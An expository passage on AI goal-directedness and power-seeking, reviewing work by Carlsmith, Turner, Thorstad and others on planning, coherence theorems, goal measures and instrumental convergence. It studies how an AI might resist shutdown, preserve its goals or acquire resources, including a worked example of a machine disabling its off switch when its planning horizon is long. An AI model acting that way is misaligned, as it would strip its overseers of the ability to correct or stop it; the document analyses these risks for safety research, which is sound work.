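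Not all human behaviour meets the standard. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is a reflex, and Carlsmith accepts that much of what people do may be closer to this than to planning a trip. He also warns against drawing the line too sharply, because all complex thinking consists of simple steps. Finding that a system runs on simple rules would therefore not show that it doesn't plan.

He leaves out several conditions that people often associate with agents. A planner doesn't need an explicit objective function, meaning an internal formula or other representation that scores outcomes, and it doesn't have to maximise expected utility. A driver who avoids the bridge whenever she feels nervous, and otherwise takes the faster route, still plans her trips, even though her choices may not fit any consistent utility function. A planner's goals can be short-term, complicated or different from one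 situation to the next. It doesn't need a body or a particular range of actions, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify. It doesn't have to operate in an open-ended way either, and can start planning when someone gives it a task and stop when the task is done. It may plan only some of the time, and it may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself.

The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, calls the resulting definition very broad, and meeting it does not by itself make a system dangerous. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers for more processing power might help in principle, but the AI may not have time to do it, so he treats a long enough time horizon as a separate condition for dangerous power-seeking.

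Carlsmith counts MuZero, AlphaZero and AlphaGo as agentic planners and, as he understood them in 2021, some self-driving cars. He excludes thermostats, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random. He also excludes forest fires, which can look purposeful because they spread from tree to tree and are hard to stop. A fire has no model of what lies on the other side of a road, and it crosses only if the wind carries embers there.

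Other cases are unclear. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long games. Carlsmith thought it was an open question whether it represents the long-term consequences of its actions or does something that only looks similar from outside. He was also unsure about GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Such a model might do something like planning as it produces text, but it may not be possible to tell from the text alone.

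A language model would be planning in Carlsmith's sense if it chose its words by predicting what would happen once someone read them. For example, a model pursuing orders for a particular supplier might recommend that supplier because it predicted that the reader would then place an order. Writing out a plan, such as an itinerary or a business plan, does not by itself qualify.

The 2025 essay explicitly separates the ability to plan from behaviour that a plan drives. It adds that a system must be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chooses. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day but stops after a week has planned but fails this condition. The system's search must also include the dangerous option. An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, points out that someone fetching coffee doesn't normally consider taking over the world to make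 sure of getting it. Usually this is because the plan is too bad to be worth considering. If an AI would choose such a plan but has never thought of it, people are safe only as long as the AI keeps overlooking it.

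## When a system can be said to have a goal

A planner scores predicted outcomes by how well they meet its goal. In the navigation program, the goal is easy to find because a programmer wrote it into the code as a rule for scoring trips. A trained neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a goal, so deciding whether the network has a goal requires a test.

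The fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function is not evidence that the system has a goal. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot only twitches at random. Its behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to every other sequence. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, condenses his argument into two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal.

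This *triviality problem* matters because only some of these utility functions give grounds for predicting that a system will seek power. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. A utility function also fits the behaviour of a robot whose motors follow a random number generator, but that robot has no such reason.

### What coherence theorems prove

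Some writers have tried to use theorems about rational choice to show that intelligent systems will have goals. Suppose a traveller prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, an aisle seat to a middle seat, and a middle seat to a window seat, and will pay £1 for any swap she prefers. Starting at the window, she pays to move to the middle, then to the aisle, then back to the window, and ends up in the same seat £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. These writers argue that any agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility is open to losses of this kind, that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, and that they will therefore maximise expected utility.

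The theorem that people cite most often in support is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem proves that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
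- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

None of this mentions money pumps. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) reviews the results cited for the claim about losses and finds that none of them proves it. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be certain to lose money, but only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they place no limits on its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns strategies that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. A follow-up post,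 *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the supposed theorem more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

Completeness is the weak point. Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A collector may prefer neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between them, the dollar would make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

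She could still lose a dollar by swapping the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swapping the album for the egg alone. But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness without making her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming.

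The collector clearly wants things, but no utility function over eggs and albums fits her preferences. Shah's argument still applies to her, because it allows utility functions over whole histories, and one of these can rank her actual history of swaps highest. So an agent can have goals even when no ordinary utility function fits its preferences, and a contrived one can be found for any system, including one without goals.

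Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker connection, in which these arguments may still count against behaviour that they don't rule out. Training practice gives this some support. If developers score a system on the outcomes it achieves, training will tend to remove a habit of trading in circles, even though some utility function ranks that behaviour highest. In that case, however, the pressure toward goals comes from the training rather than from a theorem.

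### The intentional stance

The reply to Shah accepts his logic but proposes testing instead whether it is a good idea to model the system as maximising utility. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had developed a similar idea about minds in general. Someone who takes the *physical stance* toward a system predicts its behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

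*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. A program that plays Go well is much easier to describe by its goal. The paper applies this even to AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

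The simplicity criterion also excludes the twitching robot because, as Yudkowsky argued about coin flips, a goal of producing one exact sequence takes as long to describe as the sequence itself.

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. In their simulation, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On the *device* explanation, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it. On the *agent* explanation, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. The calculation starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

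P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because a device was so unlikely to reach that balloon. When the triangle followed the walls, the rule "turn right at a wall" explained its path better than a desire to avoid them.

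Whether a system counts as having a goal depends on which explanations the observer considers. In one run, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned back for another. The agent explanation was much more probable if the calculation allowed an agent to change its goal, but otherwise the device explanation was more probable. A triangle that moved purposefully to an empty corner would have matched none of the four goals considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

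### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A system can also be more or less goal-directed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures this by how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and walks one way or the other. The hypothesis is that it wants the cheese. But a prediction that it always goes to the cheese would fail completely the first time it went the wrong way, so the measure uses a range of *noisy* goal-pursuers, from perfect to hopeless. Each one achieves a certain average utility and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness in this sense is called entropy, hence the name *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision, a noisy goal-pursuer takes each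 action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how reliably it pursues the goal. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and as β grows, it almost always takes the best action.

The score is the average advantage of the best-fitting noisy goal-pursuer over random choice:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ *q*(action) − log₂ (1 ÷ number of actions)]

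*q*(action) is the probability that the noisy goal-pursuer would take the action the system actually took. When there are several decisions, one adds up the advantages before averaging. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, as in Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, though here the bits measure success at prediction rather than the rarity of an outcome.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting goal-pursuer also does so with probability 0.9, while random choice gives each direction 0.5. When the mouse goes to the cheese, the goal hypothesis gains log₂ (0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. When the mouse goes the other way, the hypothesis loses about 2.32 bits, because it gave that direction a probability of only 0.1. The average is

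0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A more confident prediction, that a goal-pursuer would go to the cheese 99 per cent of the time, would gain only about 0.32 bits on average, because each of the mouse's mistakes would lower the score so much. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that always does so scores 1, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

A mouse that always walks left is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time, so its score with respect to cheese is 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53, the same as one that finds it 90 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident. They note that a minus sign could be added for systems that do worse than chance.

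On this measure, doubling every utility does not change a system's score, and a system scores 0 for any outcome it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so ten choices among four actions allow up to 20 bits. If the goal is unknown, one can try many utility functions and take the highest score.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. The score fell toward 0 as they made the agent act randomly more often. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the enlarged goal fell even for agents that played perfectly, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. The search over many utility functions still gave a high score, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and this narrower goal predicted their behaviour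 better than the enlarged one.

They also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. In their example, a system directed at outcomes next week must also be directed at outcomes tomorrow. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant outcome, but may mistake a means for the goal itself.

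The triviality problem returns if goal-directedness is measured with respect to a system's own actions, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the maximum score, given a wide enough choice of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure it with respect to outcomes in the environment. They add that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. A low score doesn't rule out a goal, since the observer may not have thought to measure the outcome the system pursues. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a simpler measure that is easier to compute. They check whether a system's behaviour is nearly the best possible for many *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations.

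### Goals as internal states

Dennett, Orseau and MacDermott give *behavioural* accounts, on which a system has a goal if we can predict what it does from that goal. On a *structural* account, a goal is an internal state that steers the system's behaviour. The thermostat's setting is a simple example, since turning the dial changes the temperature at which the room settles. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes similar interventions to test whether a system has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal.

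Finding such a state would solve problems that behavioural measures can't. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that working out the algorithm a network has learned might show which outcomes it is directed at, and that the answer might hold in new situations. In 2024 they considered this research too immature to rely on.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a goal always corresponds to a state that can be found in the system. Two systems may seek cheese by entirely different mechanisms, and one system may use several, so a detector that works on one mechanism may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might search for "something yellow" in a place where all the yellow things are cheese. Similarly, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she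 knows it.

To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a second program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against structural accounts. Sorting data points into two groups is hardly a goal, and someone could presumably identify a network's task by running it on examples of both, which would mean that the weights contain the information. The experiment shows that a goal can be hard to read from raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of detector may explain the failure.

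Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes two ways a system's goals might fit into the rest of its thinking. In *clean* goal-directedness, the system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for pursuing whatever is in it. The engine includes the system's world model and its ability to reason about means and ends. The navigation program is clean because a new rule for scoring trips redirects the same model and search. In *messy* goal-directedness, the system pursues goals through a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that different situations set off, and nobody can neatly separate its goals from its beliefs and abilities.

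Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. They can usually make a decent first attempt at a task they have never done before, which takes a general ability to reason about means. But someone may want a biscuit only when they walk past the jar, and a bond trader may rely on instincts she could not justify. Those instincts can make her faster and better than a colleague who reasons through every trade, although they would not work in another market. Carlsmith concludes that even somewhat superhuman AI systems may stay messy to some extent, because limited computing power and a limited range of tasks favour good habits.

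Messiness affects how well a system can pursue one thing for the sake of another. In an example that Carlsmith adapted from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, two equally able men apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred loves the work itself. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. If an AI system's values and abilities are mixed together like this, it may be bad at faking enthusiasm for a task, and training may not be able to change its goals without also changing its skills. But messy systems, including people, can still be dangerous.

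### What behaviour leaves open

Even when a system is clearly pursuing something, its goal may be described in many ways. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later, and whether it really wants to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal, and both predict the same behaviour until a situation arises in which the added condition makes a difference.

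Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the available measures depend on how the observer sets up the problem. If walking either way takes a mouse into a black hole, random walking gets it there as well as any other behaviour, so its behaviour can't show whether it wants to go there. A measure built for a single agent can't handle two mice that choose at the same time and respond to each other's strategies, and the methods for several agents take exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They recommend watching how systems behave together in realistic simulations.

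The conclusion is stronger than the examples support. MacDermott and colleagues already describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and a score of 0 for the black hole correctly indicates that there is none. Imprecise goals can also support good predictions. A mouse will go to the mozzarella whether it wants cheese in general or mozzarella in particular. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings.

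Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that uncertainty remains about what an AI system will do in a new environment, even when the observer knows its goal exactly. They assume that the system chooses whatever its world model predicts will score best, and that those predictions are right in its training environment.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the result. Of five typical patients, two have good blood pressure. Both would recover with treatment 1, but only one would with treatment 0. Of the other three, one would recover only with treatment 1, another only with treatment 0, and the third with neither. Treatment 1 would cure three of the five and treatment 0 would cure two, so the AI chooses treatment 1.

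Now suppose that everyone takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the last three patients would respond, and the AI's world model could contain either of these predictions:

| | Patients cured by treatment 1 | Patients cured by treatment 0 | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible model | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Treatment 1 |
| Second possible model | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Treatment 0 |

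Both models match everything that happened in training, so no amount of watching the AI there would show which one it has.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule a choice out. In the simplest case, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 would come out ahead even when every patient whose response is unknown did as badly as possible on treatment 1 and as well as possible on treatment 0. Here, treatment 1 would then cure two patients in five and treatment 0 four in five, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. If nine patients in ten already had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 cured all of them but treatment 0 only half, the comparison would be 90 per cent for treatment 1 with 55 per cent for treatment 0, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. An observer can learn more from past behaviour when the new conditions are more familiar. Bellot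 and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions to be fair or harmful.

An observer who is uncertain about the AI's goal as well as its beliefs is in a worse position than one who is uncertain only about its beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their measure, which scores a system only in situations where someone has observed it. A goal that predicts behaviour well in those situations may be a proxy that correlates with the real goal.

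### The notion that the risk argument needs

The argument that AI systems will seek power relies on predicting a system's actions from its goals. As Carlsmith puts it, if an agent wants X and knows that Y will lead to X, we should expect it to do Y. This works only if the system's goal lets us predict what it will do in situations it has never met, including ones where it could gain power, and if the system chooses some of its actions because of where it predicts they will lead.

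Performing well in familiar situations is therefore not enough to show that a system plans. AlphaGo's policy network has a goal by Dennett's standard, but it may propose good moves without reasoning about means and ends. AlphaStar is more flexible, but Carlsmith considers it brittle in some ways. It would have to be much more goal-directed before anyone could explain its good play as part of a long-term plan to gain power.

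The argument doesn't require much of what the stricter accounts include. A system with preferential gaps can still recognise that it needs to keep running to get any of the outcomes it prefers. The system doesn't need a separate goal slot either, as long as its mix of habits and desires still leads it to find new means to the same ends when circumstances change. Nor must the goal be precise, since money would help someone who wants cheese about as much as someone who wants mozzarella. Precision matters more for predicting what the system would do with power.

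Behavioural tests can support a claim of this kind if they change the system's circumstances and check whether it finds a new route to the same outcome, as some tests on language-model agents try to do. Evidence about internal states would also show whether the same mechanism is at work in each case. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith assumes that the systems he discusses pursue goals in this sense, but treats whether advanced systems will do so as a separate question. A network might do very well on everything in its training and behave competently elsewhere without its actions consistently working toward any particular outcome. He considers confusion about goal-directedness one of the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment could be seriously mistaken, particularly for neural networks whose workings nobody understands.

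## Why planning toward many different goals leads to seeking power

Predicting what a planner will do normally requires knowing its goal, but some steps can be predicted without it because they help with almost any goal. People who want to open a bakery, run for office or retire early all have a reason to save money. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that advanced AI systems would similarly have reasons to take many of the same steps, whatever their final goals.

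Bostrom built on Omohundro's work and arrived at five intermediate aims, which Carlsmith lists with a reason for each:

- *Self-preservation*: a system that still exists can go on working toward its goal.
- *Goal preservation*: a system that keeps its present goal will go on pursuing it.
- *Cognitive improvement*: a system that thinks better will pursue its goal more successfully.
- *Technological development*: more powerful technology is useful for most purposes.
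- *Resource acquisition*: so are money, materials, energy and computing power.

Carlsmith treats all five as forms of *power*, which he loosely defines as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. This makes power useful almost by definition. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking", since an agent with more options is more likely to have one that it ranks highly.

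Bostrom argues that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, achieving these aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that an argument like this needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the chances of achieving the goal, we have to say what we are comparing those chances with, just as we have to choose a baseline when measuring optimisation. An example with fixed payoffs avoids this difficulty because we can compare two options directly.

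### The switch-off example

Suppose a machine earns 1 unit for every step it spends on its task, and its owner plans to switch it off after step 3. The machine can use its first step to disable the switch, but it earns nothing for that step. If its planning horizon is 10 steps, it earns 3 units if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, so a planner that maximises total units will disable the switch.

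| Planning horizon | Units if it accepts | Units if it prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 | 2 | Accept |
| 4 steps | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 10 steps | 3 | 9 | Prevent |
| 100 steps | 3 | 99 | Prevent |

The owner could subtract a penalty for disabling the switch. With a horizon of 10 steps, any penalty above 6 units makes accepting the switch-off the better choice, but with a horizon of 100 steps, the penalty has to exceed 96. A penalty that works on short tasks may therefore fail on long ones. The penalty also has to cover every way of preventing the switch-off, including ones the owner hasn't thought of, such as persuading a colleague to cancel it.

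The attempt might also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the machine has wasted a step and its owner still switches it off after step 3, so it earns 2 units. Over 10 steps, the attempt earns 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p* units on average. This is more than the 3 units the machine earns without the attempt if *p* is above 1/7. Over 100 steps, *p* only has to be above 1/97.

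The numbers would be the same whether the machine were translating documents or making bolts. The calculation includes no fear of death and gives no value to the machine's own survival, so it doesn't matter whether the human wish to dominate is a product of evolution. With a horizon of 3 steps, the machine lets its owner switch it off.

A similar calculation applies to other aims on Bostrom's list. Suppose the owner plans to give the machine a new task after step 3 instead of switching it off. Work on the new task earns nothing under the old one, so the machine again compares 3 units with 9. If nobody plans to interfere, the machine can still spend one step acquiring equipment that doubles its output, which raises its total over 10 steps from 10 units to 18.

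*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed to do what any of its current goals requires. This may be right about rationality, but the machine in the example chooses before its goal changes. It scores both futures by the goal it has when it chooses, so it will still prefer 9 units to 3.

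### The power-seeking theorem

The switch-off example has only one goal and a payoff for every step. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen across many goals, and whether the worry about power-seeking comes only from imagining AI systems as human.

Suppose an agent can either be switched off or keep running, and that if it keeps running it can choose one of three things to do. That makes four possible outcomes. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a three in four chance that the agent has to keep running to get its favourite, and so has a reason to avoid being switched off.

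Turner and colleagues' proof starts from any set of rewards and considers every way of shuffling them among the states, so it does not need to assume that every end state is equally likely to be the favourite. For example, rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in 6 of them, and one of the others gets it in 18. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many shuffles favour that action as favour the alternative.

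They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from state *s* onward, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor γ. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off has a power of 0.5, because it can only receive that one state's reward, which averages 0.5. An agent that can move to either of two lasting states and stay there gets the higher of two random rewards, which averages about 0.67. With three such states,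 the average is 0.75.

The theorem's symmetry condition is that the options that follow one action must include a copy of the options that follow the other, with only the names of the states changed. Being switched off is a single state that leads nowhere else, so almost any other set of options includes a copy of it. In the video game Pac-Man, the player may be able to go left into a ghost and end the game, or go right and still have thousands of possible futures. Turner and colleagues proved that going right is better for most reward functions when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

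Seeking power can be a detour, so the result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north keeps three end states within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of them. Going north gives the agent more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because going north-east already leads to the best end state for the rest.

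The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it acts optimally. Optimal action can require knowledge that no real agent has. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. They offer a second definition of power based on the best policy the agent knows. They also warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

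### Beyond optimal agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any decision-making procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function or a number. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it choose from the first set, rearranging them can make it choose from the second.

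Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A perfect maximiser dies under two of the six possible orders and survives under the other four. Each order that leads to death can be rearranged into two that lead to survival, by swapping death's value with that of either fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every setting (here, an order of values) that leads to a smaller set of outcomes has *n* rearrangements of its own that lead to a larger set, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger set.

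The procedure does not have to be intelligent. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of the six numbers lead to survival. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always walks into the ghost, because that procedure is not retargetable.

Whether most settings lead to survival depends on what the settings control. Suppose a player in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. If the procedure attaches values to actions, four of the five actions it could value most kill the player. If it attaches values to outcomes, and most outcomes require the player to be alive, then most settings make it climb down the ladder. The tendency to survive therefore appears in procedures that choose actions for their consequences, as planners do.

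Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. DQN, an early program from DeepMind, never learned to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward outside that room could change its behaviour. A method that can explore three more rooms will find a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values will make it leave to get the sword. They argued in 2022 that training an agent by reinforcement learning was not yet dangerous because such agents could not learn actions complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. On this account, better training would make such agents less safe.

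### Whether trained goals resemble random draws

One of Thorstad's main objections to the theorems is that nobody chooses an AI system's reward function by shuffling numbers. The theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, but the risk depends on the choices designers actually make. Suppose the designers succeed 19 times out of 20 in making the system prefer being switched off when they ask. It will then resist only once in 20 times, even though three quarters of all shuffles still favour resisting. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

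Thorstad gives a human example. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. In most shuffles of the correct moral values, one of the three bad options ranks highest. But this gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her.

He also attacks the way the theorems count states. He replaces the switched-off state with *Dreamland*, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same reasoning most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps agents would go there, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as one. But then the number of states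 is a poor guide to how an agent will behave, which undermines the argument that it will avoid being switched off.

This is a serious problem for the counting argument because, as with Flint's definition of optimisation, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. But the switch-off example doesn't rely on counting states. A machine that earns units by translating documents gets nothing from counting sheep, so it would lose just as many units if it were sent to Dreamland after step 3 as if it were switched off. We can therefore test instrumental convergence one goal at a time, by asking whether power would help achieve that goal.

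This is closer to how Carlsmith uses the idea. His claim covers only systems that have the three properties in his definition and already misbehave in some situation because they are planning toward a problematic goal. He expects that, by default, such a system will also seek power in unintended ways in some situations. He regards this as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. For example, training might make a system stop considering plans that involve gaining power, since developers will penalise any such attempt they see. Carlsmith would welcome this but doubts that it will be easy, because the system's planning would have to consistently ignore the benefits of power even though its world model would be good enough to show them.

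A trained system's goals may also differ from the reward function used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward afterwards. They speculate that different rewards would still instil different goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Thorstad objects that this claim goes well beyond what they have proved and needs its own argument.

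The tendency may be weak even if goals are chosen at random. *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward preserving its desires. In summarising these results, Thorstad adds a bias toward preserving options and notes that the tendency holds only for these few aims. This supports part of Bostrom's list, but gives no general support to the claim that agents would tend to acquire resources. Gallow also argues that taking power away from people may not preserve options, since it could leave the agent with fewer other agents to interact with.

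### How much power a system would seek

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so strongly that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but a system can have a reason to seek power without seeking very much of it. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

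In the switch-off example, other values of this kind work like the penalty. If the machine cares about obeying its owner, and treats disobedience as equivalent to losing 7 units, it will accept the switch-off over 10 steps but not over 100. To predict its behaviour, we need to know how much such values matter to it and how much it could gain by overriding them.

Carlsmith agrees that people often don't seek power, but he thinks this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Most people don't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too small to justify the effort. But most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People also live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws that punish many ways of gaining power, and they have moral objections to some of those ways. A system far more capable than the people around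 it might find power as easy to get as the cheque. Other people's abilities and the law would then restrain it less, and more would depend on whether it had anything like moral objections.

Thorstad argues that critics of AI shouldn't assume it would lack moral restraints. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so a superintelligent one would presumably understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. He recognises that a system could understand this without being motivated by it, but he thinks those who predict catastrophe must give a reason to expect the motivation to be missing. Carlsmith also sees motivation as the difficulty. He expects advanced systems to learn what people want as they become more capable, but he treats getting them to pursue it as a separate task.

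An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), deals with resources directly. As Thorstad describes it, its universe consists of regions with equal numbers of bits. A bit can be 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). An agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but weights them differently in each region.

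Suppose the region where people live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3. If the agent turns a 1 into an X in the human region and uses the energy to make a 1 in the other region, then at each later step it loses 1 unit of value and gains 3. It will keep taking energy from the human region as long as the other region has 0s to convert. An agent that gave the human region no weight would lose nothing by doing this.

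Thorstad is not surprised that an agent that cares little about people would treat them badly, and compares this to his own habit of grinding coffee beans every morning. He adds that the designers could give the human region a large weight, so that resources would flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expected that people would still be unhappy, because the agent would arrange the region according to its own preferences, and human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that their theorems do not establish this. The underlying disagreement is about whether developers can give a system the right goals.

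### Why strategic awareness matters

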